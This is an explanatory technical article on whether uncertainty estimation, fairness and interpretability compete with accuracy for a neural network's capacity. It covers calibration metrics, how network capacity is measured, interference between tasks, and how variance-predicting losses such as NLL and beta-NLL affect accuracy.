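# Uncertainty estimation, accuracy, fairness and interpretability in one neural network: what they share and where they conflict

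## The claim that safety techniques share one network's capacity

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers who put such networks into cars, clinics or factories usually need more than correct answers. They also need to know how far to trust each answer, whether the network works about equally well for different groups of people, and how it arrived at an output. Researchers treat these needs as separate fields (uncertainty estimation, fairness and interpretability) and have developed separate techniques for each.

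Pedestrian detection in a self-driving car involves all of them. The network marks each person it finds in the camera's street images with a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the network cannot tell with confidence whether something is in the way.

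The network should also detect every group of pedestrians equally often, but real detectors do not. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, labeled for pedestrians' age and gender and, in one dataset, skin tone. The detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults, by 20.14% on average. The gaps by gender and skin tone were only 1.19% and 0.44%, although at night the detectors missed a larger share of women than of men. The size of the skin-tone gap remains unsettled, since *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found higher miss rates for people with darker skin. When a detector misses a child, investigators will also want to know why, which requires some insight into the network's computation.

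Group fairness means that some statistic of a model's predictions or errors, here the miss rate, is equal across groups defined by a protected attribute such as age. Interpretability means that people can understand how the model works.

In the simplest design, one set of weights has to serve all these purposes. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) warned in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that safety techniques may therefore interfere with each other, because they draw on the same capacity (roughly, how much a network of a given size can represent). Whether the warning is right depends a good deal on what an uncertainty estimator has to do and how it does it.

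### What an uncertainty estimate should get right

Some errors are unavoidable given the data. A blurred frame may not contain enough information to settle whether a dark shape is a person, and a household's electricity use in the next hour depends on decisions that can only partly be inferred from past consumption. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Other errors come from gaps in what the network has learned. In the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022), Maram Akila and Joachim Sicking imagine a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time, which the network's training images did not prepare it for. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data, such as enough images of people in lion costumes, can reduce it.

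The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the two-way scheme and proposes a replacement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) collects further objections, including that where an uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate questions. Sicking and colleagues point out that, in practice, engineers often cannot separate the two kinds cleanly because training sets for real applications sample the possible inputs so sparsely. The terms remain useful here because most estimators are designed mainly to measure one or the other.

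Whatever its source, stated uncertainty should match the errors that actually occur. This match is calibration. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be right. To measure departures from that, engineers sort predictions into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

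ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where group m holds n_m of the n predictions. Suppose a detector marks 100 objects as pedestrians. For 60 of them it gives a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of the 60 really are people, an accuracy of 0.8. For the other 40 it gives 0.6, and 26 are people, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

An uncertainty estimator can have a low ECE and still be useless. Seventy-four of those 100 objects were people, so a detector that gave all 100 a confidence of 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not distinguish the 26 false alarms from the people. Sicking and colleagues mention this weakness and add that averaging can hide overconfidence on safety-critical scenes if the network is underconfident elsewhere. They suggest computing ECE separately for safety-critical scenes.

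ECE is also defined only for sets of predictions, whereas training needs a score for each one. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A detector that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.11 if a pedestrian is there and 2.30 if not (with natural logarithms; lower is better), so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. A network achieves the best possible average NLL when its probabilities match the true ones.

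But Sicking and colleagues call NLL a hybrid of performance and uncertainty quality, since a network can improve its NLL by getting more answers right or by producing better confidence estimates. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) adds that NLL does not measure calibration directly and that networks trained on such scores are often uncalibrated.

### Four families of estimator

A network with a variance output predicts both its main answer, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and the spread of the error for that input, and it learns the two together. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such networks with a negative log-likelihood loss. This loss rises when the error is large compared with the predicted variance. It also rises with the variance itself, which penalizes predicting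 a huge variance for every input.

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network on each pass. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) describe in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keeps dropout active after training. It runs the same input through the network many times, averages the outputs and estimates uncertainty from their spread. Gal and Ghahramani present it as a way to estimate uncertainty without giving up test accuracy.

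A deep ensemble is a set of complete networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use five by default. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' outputs. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs and tend to disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement is a signal of epistemic uncertainty.

Post-hoc rescaling corrects a trained network's confidence without changing the network. In temperature scaling, the best-known version, engineers multiply the network's raw class scores by a single positive number before converting them into probabilities. They choose that number using data held back from training.

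### The claim as an argument

Sicking and colleagues, who worked mainly at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and the carmaker Volkswagen, wrote for engineers who must choose an uncertainty estimator and test it. They observe that requirements often conflict, and that an uncertainty estimator should reduce the network's performance on its main task only slightly, if at all. They add that engineers might also face trade-offs between uncertainty estimators and techniques for interpretability or fairness, "as all of them share the same neural capacities". Engineers must also work within limits on latency, storage and system complexity.

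The wording is cautious, and other parts of the paper make it more so. Uncertainty quality and performance are, they write, in most cases orthogonal requirements, though they may conflict in practice, for instance where a mechanism uses shared weights for both. As for interpretability and fairness, trade-offs or synergies "can be expected" but are difficult to quantify, because the techniques vary so much. The passage contains no measurement. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be this:

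1. A network's capacity is limited.
2. Estimating uncertainty uses some of it.
3. Fairness and interpretability use some of it as well.
4. Therefore more of one means less of another.

This is stronger than what Sicking and colleagues wrote, since their "might" has gone. It does make each step open to a separate test.

The premise that capacity is limited is the least controversial, but the limit applies only when engineers keep the system's size fixed. Sicking and colleagues write that dropout reduces capacity because each pass leaves out some of the weights, and that an ensemble increases it because several models learn the same task.

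The premise that uncertainty estimation uses capacity does not hold for temperature scaling. This method multiplies all class scores by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged and so preserves every decision and the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. The benefit of temperature scaling is also modest. Sicking and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily carry over from familiar data to data unlike the training set. The premise looks more plausible for variance outputs, where shared weights have to produce both the answer and its error bar.

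The evidence on fairness and interpretability is so far indirect. Li and colleagues found that under some conditions, such as brighter scenes, the detectors were both fairer and better at detection. Because the lighting changed and the networks did not, this is weak evidence about how a fairness technique would affect accuracy, but it does show that fairness and accuracy can rise together. On interpretability, *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) reports an argument that there is no strict trade-off when engineers can pick the most interpretable of several models that perform about equally well, as they often can. It is unclear whether they would have that choice for a network that processes camera images.

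Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the network is already using its full capacity. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, show this for a simple model in which several tasks share one module. The module reduces the input to r numbers, and each task computes its answer from them with its own weights. If the tasks are linear regressions, each needs only one number, a particular weighted sum of the inputs. With k tasks and r at least k, the module can give each task its own sum, and no task does worse because of the sharing.

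When r is smaller than k, the outcome depends on the tasks. Two tasks that need the same weighted sum can share it with r = 1, but two that need different sums may have to use a compromise. So a full network produces conflict only between goals that require different things of it. According to Wu and colleagues, spare capacity also has a drawback, because tasks that share nothing cannot help one another, which hurts a task with little data. Such help is one possible explanation for the "synergies" that Sicking and colleagues mention.

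*Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in trained networks. Jointly learned domains interfered less as capacity grew, though each increase helped less than the one before. Both works concern ordinary prediction tasks, so their results apply to safety techniques only by analogy.

### Conflicts with other causes

Goals can also conflict for reasons other than limited network capacity. When Guo and colleagues made image classifiers deeper and wider, classification error could fall, but the ECE rose substantially. If accuracy and calibration had been competing for capacity, adding more should have helped. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause, but they point to the training loss. Once a network classifies almost all training images correctly, it can still lower its NLL by becoming more confident. In one run, test error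 fell from 29% to 27% while the network overfitted to NLL. These networks date from 2017, and Mattei and Loureiro cite later theoretical results in which calibration does not simply worsen with size.

The loss also explains a drawback of networks that output a variance. Sicking and colleagues note that these networks minimise negative log-likelihood (NLL) instead of squared error, which typically makes their main prediction somewhat worse, at least on the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that using ensembles to improve calibration may leak more private information from the training data. An ensemble adds networks, so a shortage of capacity is very unlikely to be the reason.

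In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicts to the goals themselves. They argue that each goal requires something to stay constant under some change in the process that generates the data, and that goals conflict when these requirements are incompatible. As an invented example, a rule that detection scores must not vary with a pedestrian's age can conflict with accuracy if body height, which varies with age, is a useful cue. The position paper illustrates the idea with case studies from the literature and a simulation on synthetic data, so it offers a possible explanation more than a measured one.

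Engineers can tell these explanations apart by enlarging the network. If two goals conflict because the network is too small for both, the conflict should fade as the network grows. If the conflict comes from the loss or the definitions, a larger network may not help and may make it worse, as Guo and colleagues saw with calibration.

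## What network capacity means

Researchers measure a network's capacity in at least four ways, and a change that raises one measure may barely affect another. Whether two goals compete for the same capacity therefore depends partly on the measure.

### Parameters, functions and bits

The number of parameters (the weights and a few other adjustable numbers) is the easiest measure of capacity to report, but it is a rough guide because the arrangement of the parameters also matters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to reproduce lists of random facts. They varied the number of layers and the width, which is the number of values each layer passes on. At a fixed width, extra layers let a network hold more facts, but the increase was less than proportional.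 In one-layer networks, the number of facts grew exponentially with the width.

Capacity can also mean the set of functions that a network can compute. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) distinguishes representational capacity, which includes every function that some setting of the weights would produce, from effective capacity, which includes only those that a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. A setting of the weights that serves both accuracy and uncertainty estimation may therefore exist even if training never reaches it.

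A third measure is the number of bits that a network can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the information in a sequence minus the bits still needed to encode it with the network's help, which is the NLL in base-2 logarithms. If a sequence carries 700 bits and its NLL after training is 100 bits, the network has memorised 600. As the dataset grows, the total memorised levels off, and Morris and colleagues take this plateau, about 3.6 bits per parameter, as the capacity. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

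Other experiments give different constants. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits per parameter for a time-series model and 1.0 for a vision model, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for one family of transformers. The amount of training accounts for at least some of the spread. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after 100 repetitions. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model. It reports a measured capacity of zero for some models on its largest dataset, because training stopped before the adapter had stored any sequence well enough to count.

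Basareh and colleagues go further and dispute that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They tuned the training settings by automated search, allowed up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact, and looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could reproduce a whole list without error. Over lists of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier work to short training and weak tuning. But width does not measure total storage. The vocabulary grew with the list, so the table that holds a vector for each word grew too. Random facts cannot be compressed, so for long lists much of the information must be in that table.

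### Shares of a layer's dimensions

The measure closest to the idea of goals competing inside a network is the share of a layer's dimensions that each feature receives. A feature is some property of the input, such as the presence of a vertical edge. A layer of width D has D dimensions, and it represents each feature as a direction in that space. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity given to feature i as

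C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the vector that the layer assigns to feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures the strength of the feature's own signal, and the denominator adds the interference from features that point in similar directions. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and one that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. Three features of equal strength, spread at 120 degrees to one another in a two-dimensional layer, get 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each. Their shares add up to 2, and in general the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

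Such overlap is called superposition, and it allows a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the number of extra features rises as the features become sparser, meaning that each is absent from more inputs. Overlap causes little interference between features that seldom occur together.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out how training should divide the dimensions among features in a simple model with one layer of squaring units. Features that share dimensions each receive capacity until a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for all of them. A feature gets a whole dimension if the benefit of extra capacity is still above that amount at full capacity, and gets nothing if the benefit is below it even at zero capacity. With six features and three units, if five of the features are equally important, the sixth always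 gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others. Whether the rest share depends on their kurtosis, which is high when most of a signal's variation comes from rare, large values. If the kurtosis is 3 (that of a normal distribution) or less, no features share dimensions in this model, so the most important ones get a full dimension each and the layer drops the rest.

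*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's random starting weights can leave neurons responding to several features even when there is room to keep them apart. Overlap alone therefore does not prove that a network is short of capacity.

### Three signals through a narrow layer

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear network, where this kind of superposition doesn't help. Suppose three independent signals, each with variance 1, must pass through a hidden layer, and each of three tasks has to reconstruct a different one. The loss is the sum of the three squared errors, weighted by 1, 0.5 and 0.3. A task that receives no information about its signal can only guess the average, which gives an average squared error of 1.

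At width 3, the network passes every signal and the loss is 0. At width 2, the best solution passes the first two signals and drops the third, for a loss of 0.3. At width 1, the best solution passes only the first signal, and the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

At width 2, an equal mixture of the second and third signals in the second hidden unit does worse. Each of those two tasks recovers half of its signal's variance, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.4. By the formula above, each signal has a capacity of ½. The weights therefore work as a ranking. Raising the third weight from 0.3 to 0.49 doesn't help the third task, but at 0.51 its signal completely replaces the second.

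*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for a mixture of linear tasks. The best layer of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the variance the feature contributes to that task. When the layer is too narrow to keep every feature, it therefore first drops those of tasks that are rare or that spread their information over many weak features.

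The outcome changes if the second and third tasks both depend on the second signal. Width 2 is then enough for a loss of 0, and the two tasks help each other, because examples of either one train the same hidden unit and their weights add up to 0.8. If the first task's weight were 0.7, a layer of width 1 would carry the shared signal, although neither task alone could displace the first signal.

The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian detector with an uncertainty estimate. If the detector already finds people using the cues that reveal a likely mistake, such as blur or darkness, the estimate needs little or no extra width. It competes with detection for width only where it needs cues that the detector would otherwise discard. Real networks are not linear, so a sparse third signal might survive in part by overlapping with the others.

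### Interference between tasks in trained networks

The most direct evidence on sharing comes from research on multi-task learning, which means training one network for several outputs. Wu and colleagues trained one network on six text-classification tasks and varied the width of the shared part from 5 to 500 units. Average accuracy peaked at 85.1%, at a width of 100. Six separate networks, each at its own best width, averaged 82.6% with a combined width of 1,205 units.

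Accuracy fell on two of the six tasks, from 91.5% to 89.5% for classifying sentences as subjective or objective and from 85.7% to 78.7% for classifying questions by type. Much of the average gain came from two datasets, movie reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On the other four tasks taken together, the shared network was slightly less accurate than the separate ones (83.5% against 84.3%). Wu and colleagues chose the width with the best average accuracy, so it is unclear whether the two tasks that lost accuracy needed more capacity or were a poor match for the other tasks.

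How engineers combine the losses matters as well. The usual method is a weighted sum, as in the three-signal example. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied linear networks whose shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks. They show that when the tasks are correlated in certain ways, some solutions that treat all tasks about equally well are out of reach for every choice of weights, even though no other solution is better for all tasks at once. In an experiment they predicted the forces on three joints of a robot arm through a layer of width 1. With 100,000 random sets of weights, the solutions clustered where one or two of the tasks did well at the expense of the rest. Two training methods that combine the tasks' gradients in other ways did find balanced solutions. (A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the weights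 to reduce a loss.)

The proofs cover only linear networks, mainly those whose shared layer is either one unit wide or one unit too narrow to serve every goal fully. Hu and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which a well-tuned weighted sum matched or beat the specialised methods. Still, their result is a reason for caution when a network cannot serve one of its goals, because the network may be wide enough for a more balanced compromise than the weighted sum can find, even if it is too narrow to serve all of them fully.

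More recent work looks at how a network's size affects what it learns during training. Huang and colleagues first trained networks on 32 linear tasks that appeared at very different frequencies. The narrow networks failed on the rare tasks, even when trained ten times longer, although they could handle each task on its own. Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. They controlled how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per training batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies.

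They trace this partly to forgetting. In one experiment they withheld a rare task for many steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time but lost it as training on the frequent tasks resumed, while wide networks kept enough to build on. In the language models, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction the invented task required. In a selected group of neurons, the similarity was close to zero in the model with 1 billion parameters and about 0.10 in the model with 20 million, where it varied widely from batch to batch. They describe this as one explanation among several, and did not test models above 4 billion parameters.

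Making a network larger does not always help. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) trained one network to perform many simulated control tasks. Increasing its size beyond 20 million parameters brought no meaningful improvement, and adding tasks still reduced performance.

### Four causes of conflict and a growth test

These results suggest at least four different reasons why one goal may suffer when engineers add another.

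In a capacity shortage, no setting of the weights fully meets both goals at the network's given size. The three-signal network at width 2 is the clearest example.

When gradients interfere, a good setting of the weights exists, but training updates for one goal keep undoing progress on the other. This happened in the narrow networks that forgot rare tasks, but they also lacked the width for all 32 tasks, so the two causes are hard to separate.

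Too little data can look like too little capacity. Wu and colleagues constructed two tasks with nearly identical best solutions and trained them through a shared layer of width 1. When the inputs of the two tasks varied in different directions, adding the second task worsened performance on the first if the second had few examples, and improved it if the second had enough. The width was 1 in both cases, so the harm did not come from a lack of capacity.

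Finally, the goals may be impossible to satisfy together by definition. Suppose a single output has to equal two independent signals, each with variance 1. The best output is their average, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.5 on each. Widening the network can't reduce this error, because the two goals require different values from the same output.

To test how network size affects the conflict between two goals, engineers train networks of several sizes on the same data with the same procedure. At each size, they train one network for both goals and one for each goal alone. For each goal, the conflict is the gap in performance between the joint network and the network trained for that goal alone. Engineers then compare this gap across sizes.

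| Cause | Likely effect of a larger network | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity shortage | The gap shrinks, and closes once everything needed fits | Search for weights at the original size that serve both goals; finding them rules a shortage out |
| Interfering gradients | The gap often shrinks too | Keep the size and change the task frequencies or the optimiser |
| Too little data | Uncertain; overfitting may widen the gap | Keep the size and add examples |
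| Incompatible definitions | A gap remains at every size | Prove the conflict on paper, or relax one definition |

The comparison with single-purpose networks is essential. Without it, engineers could mistake the general improvement that comes with size for a fading conflict.

The test has a serious weakness because size also changes how training proceeds, as the table's second row shows. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, larger networks had both more room and less interference between gradients, so either could explain a shrinking gap. The separate check helps distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. If that closes the gap at the original size, the network already had room for both goals.

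Keeping the training procedure fixed across network sizes can also bias a comparison, because settings that work well for a small network may work poorly for a large one. This is one reason Basareh and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each experiment. A fair comparison probably requires equal tuning effort at every size rather than identical settings.

The range of sizes tested also matters. In the three-signal example, the third task's gap is 1 at widths 1 and 2 and falls to 0 at width 3, so engineers who stopped at width 2 would wrongly conclude that size made no difference. They could make the same mistake by enlarging the wrong part of the network, since extra layers may do little when the bottleneck is one narrow layer.

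A gap that persists in larger networks is also inconclusive. In the reinforcement-learning case, overall performance stopped improving with size, which suggests that training did not use the added parameters. The larger networks had more representational capacity, but perhaps no more effective capacity.

Few researchers have run a test like this on safety goals. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) includes a small check that comes close. Changing the number of neurons per layer shifted the networks' uncertainty estimates, but the ranking of demographic groups by uncertainty seemed to stay the same. This is some evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the differences between groups. However, the networks were small, and the paper did not compare them with single-purpose counterparts. Extra layers also led to heavy overfitting on several of the datasets, which would make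 a growth test unreliable.

### Two hard cases for the first premise

The capacity argument starts from the premise that a network's capacity is limited. This is true of every finite network, but two cases cast doubt on the stronger reading that the limit is tight enough to matter.

A network can be large enough to memorise its training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, with random ones, and standard image networks still reached zero training error. Memorising these labels takes little storage. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so random labels carry about 50,000 × 3.32 = 166,000 bits. *Local Redundancy* measured 1.0 bit per parameter for a vision model. At that rate, a network with 166,000 parameters could hold the labels, and image networks commonly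 have millions.

So for a typical image classifier, the limit on how many bits it can memorise is unlikely to cause a conflict between accuracy and uncertainty estimation on the training data. Large language models, by contrast, can be trained on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise roughly 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text.

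A network with enough capacity to memorise its training set may still behave badly on other inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which had memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images. Uncertainty estimates and fairness matter most on new inputs, where perfect training scores don't determine how the network behaves. Training may also use up spare capacity that could have served other goals. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks first filled their capacity with details of individual examples and moved towards general patterns only once the dataset exceeded that capacity. Uncertainty is also harder to estimate when a classifier gets every training label right, because the training set then contains no examples of its mistakes to learn from.

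The other case is a post-hoc correction with a single parameter, such as temperature scaling. It uses almost none of the network's capacity by any of the four measures. It adds one number, which can hold only a few bits, and does not change how any hidden layer divides its dimensions. Sicking and colleagues point out that engineers who work with a finished model, or with a supplier's closed one, may have to rely on additions of this kind, which operate before or after the network. Shared capacity is hardly an issue for these engineers when they add the estimator.

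But the correction can use only information that reaches the output. Suppose the third signal in the three-signal network indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. At width 2, the hidden layer drops that signal, and rescaling the outputs cannot recover it.

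## Predicting an error bar alongside the answer

A variance output usually shares hidden layers with the main answer, whereas temperature scaling leaves the network's weights unchanged. Uncertainty estimation is therefore most likely to compete with accuracy for capacity when a network has a variance output. Such networks often give less accurate answers, but most of the difference seems to come from the loss function rather than from competition for capacity.

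### How the loss weights each example

The research mostly concerns regression, in which a network predicts a number. The network outputs a mean μ, which is its answer, and a variance σ². Engineers assume that the true value y follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and variance. For one example, leaving out a constant, the negative log-likelihood is then

NLL = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

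Training adjusts the two outputs according to the gradients of this loss:

gradient for the mean = (μ − y) / σ²

gradient for the variance = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

Only the last term of the NLL contains μ, and its gradient with respect to μ is the error divided by the predicted variance, (μ − y)/σ². With a plain squared-error loss, ½(y − μ)², the gradient is just the error, μ − y. The gradient with respect to the variance is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so training pulls the predicted variance towards the typical squared error on similar inputs.

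Suppose the network is wrong by 1 on one point and by 0.1 on another, and the predicted variances have settled at the squared errors. The sizes of the gradients for the mean are then as follows (β-NLL is a modified loss, explained below):

| | Badly fitted point | Well fitted point |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient under NLL | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 |
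| Gradient under squared error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient under β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 |

With NLL, the point that the network already fits well produces a gradient ten times as large as the point that it fits badly, whereas with squared error the gradient is only a tenth as large.

When the predicted variance matches the squared error, the NLL of a point is ½ plus the logarithm of its absolute error. Halving the error therefore lowers the NLL by 0.69, whatever the error's size. If the loss is instead half the squared error, reducing the error from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the loss by only 0.00375.

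This weighting is sensible when a high variance reflects real noise, just as readings from a good thermometer should get more weight than readings from a poor one. But the loss contains only the size of the error, and an error may also be large because the network has not yet learned that part of the problem.

### A sine curve that the network failed to learn

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how much harm this can do on a very easy task. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise level varies with the input.) They trained a network to fit the curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but still fitted the curve poorly after 10 million with NLL. Changing the optimiser did not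 help. After 2 million updates, no setting they tried had a root mean squared error (RMSE) below 0.1, although the best achievable value was 0.01.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line through the curve and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. This state is stable because errors above and below the line balance, so training does little to bend it. Random imbalances in the training batches eventually bent the line in one region. The errors there shrank, and the predicted variance shrank with them. This gave the region more weight in the loss and the rest of the curve less, so the region's fit improved further.

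Seitzer and colleagues compare this to a change in how often training samples each point. In the badly fitted region, the effective probability of sampling a point fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. They also measured how sharply the network's last-layer features changed direction from place to place. These features became more detailed only in the parts of the curve that the network later fitted well.

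A shortage of capacity cannot explain the failure. When Seitzer and colleagues changed the loss, the same architectures learned both the curve and the error bar without difficulty, so weights that served both goals existed at the original size. Larger networks did tend to do better under NLL, so a growth test alone might have suggested that the small ones lacked capacity. Of the four causes of conflict, this is closest to interfering gradients.

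The same thing happened on a less artificial task, the object-sliding data, where a network predicts how an object will move along a line, given its current state and the action of a simulated agent. With NLL, the network predicted easy cases very precisely but assigned high variance to a long tail of hard ones instead of predicting them well. Seitzer and colleagues found that these neglected cases were the most important to get right, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. Even with the best settings from a search, the RMSE was 0.0192 under NLL, against 0.0068 with squared error.

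Seitzer and colleagues describe the problem in terms of network capacity. Squared error and NLL have the same optimal mean, but they divide the network's capacity differently because they weight the data differently. Seitzer and colleagues also write that no single loss suits every task. An engineer may be happy to give little capacity to high-variance points that are noisy outliers, but will want to give more to high-variance points that are difficult and important.

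### Weakening the effect of the variance

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's NLL by σ^(2β), the predicted variance raised to the power β. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by manipulating it. (Programmers call this stopping the gradient.) The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0 this is ordinary NLL. With β = 1 the variance drops out of the mean's gradient, which is then the same as under squared error. At β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues generally recommend, the mean's gradient is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, so it is the same size for both points in the table. The extra factor makes the loss meaningless as a score, so they advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

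On both motion-prediction tasks, setting β = 0.5 eliminated the loss of accuracy. The RMSE on the object-sliding data fell to 0.0064, about the same as with squared error. For a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, the RMSE was 0.00096, compared with 0.00163 with NLL and 0.00103 with squared error.

The improvement was only partial on 12 standard datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used for such comparisons. Squared error had the best accuracy, or was statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 12. The same was true of β-NLL at 0.5 on seven datasets and NLL on five. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the RMSE was 2.25 with NLL, 1.12 with β-NLL and 0.92 with squared error. On the smallest dataset, 308 measurements of yacht hulls, β-NLL did worse than NLL, with an RMSE of 2.35 against 1.22.

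Better accuracy sometimes came with worse uncertainty estimates. When Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct small images, setting β = 0.5 reduced the error on both datasets. The log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better) rose from 2,116 to 2,220 on handwritten digits but fell from 1,940 to 1,639 on pictures of clothing. It also fell when the task was estimating depth from indoor photographs, although accuracy improved slightly.

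Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance, usually gave better log-likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate answers. On the robot-arm data, one such loss had a log-likelihood of 30.4, against 24.7 for β-NLL, but its RMSE was about a fifth higher. Choosing β is therefore partly a trade-off between accuracy and the quality of the error bars.

The method has spread anyway, probably because it needs only a small change to existing code and no extra computation. *Patch2Loc* (2025) uses it with β = 0.5 to find brain lesions, on the grounds that plain NLL settles on poor solutions. *Halo* (2026) uses it for forecasting because it is more stable, and *CAAL* (2026) includes it as a standard baseline for atmospheric data.

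### Accuracy no worse than without the error bar

Seitzer and colleagues compared losses with one another. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard by comparing the full network with a mean-only baseline. The baseline keeps only the parts of the network that the mean depends on and is trained with squared error. The paper calls the full network "faithful" if its mean is, on average, at least as accurate as the baseline's. A growth test needs the same comparison with a single-purpose network, but the paper makes it at only one size.

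Engineers could meet the standard by training one network for the mean, freezing it, and then training a separate network for the variance. Stirn and colleagues object that someone has to decide when to stop training the mean network, and that the variance network must relearn much of what the mean network has learned. For example, two image networks would probably both learn to detect edges.

Their own method keeps a shared trunk (the layers that both outputs use) and changes training in two ways. It multiplies the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the NLL's division by that variance. It also stops the variance's gradient at the trunk, so errors in the predicted variance adjust only the variance output's own layers.

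After the two changes, the trunk and the mean's own layers receive exactly the same updates as in the mean-only baseline. So if both networks start from the same weights and train on the data in the same order, their means stay identical at every step. The variance output learns from whatever features the trunk develops for the mean.

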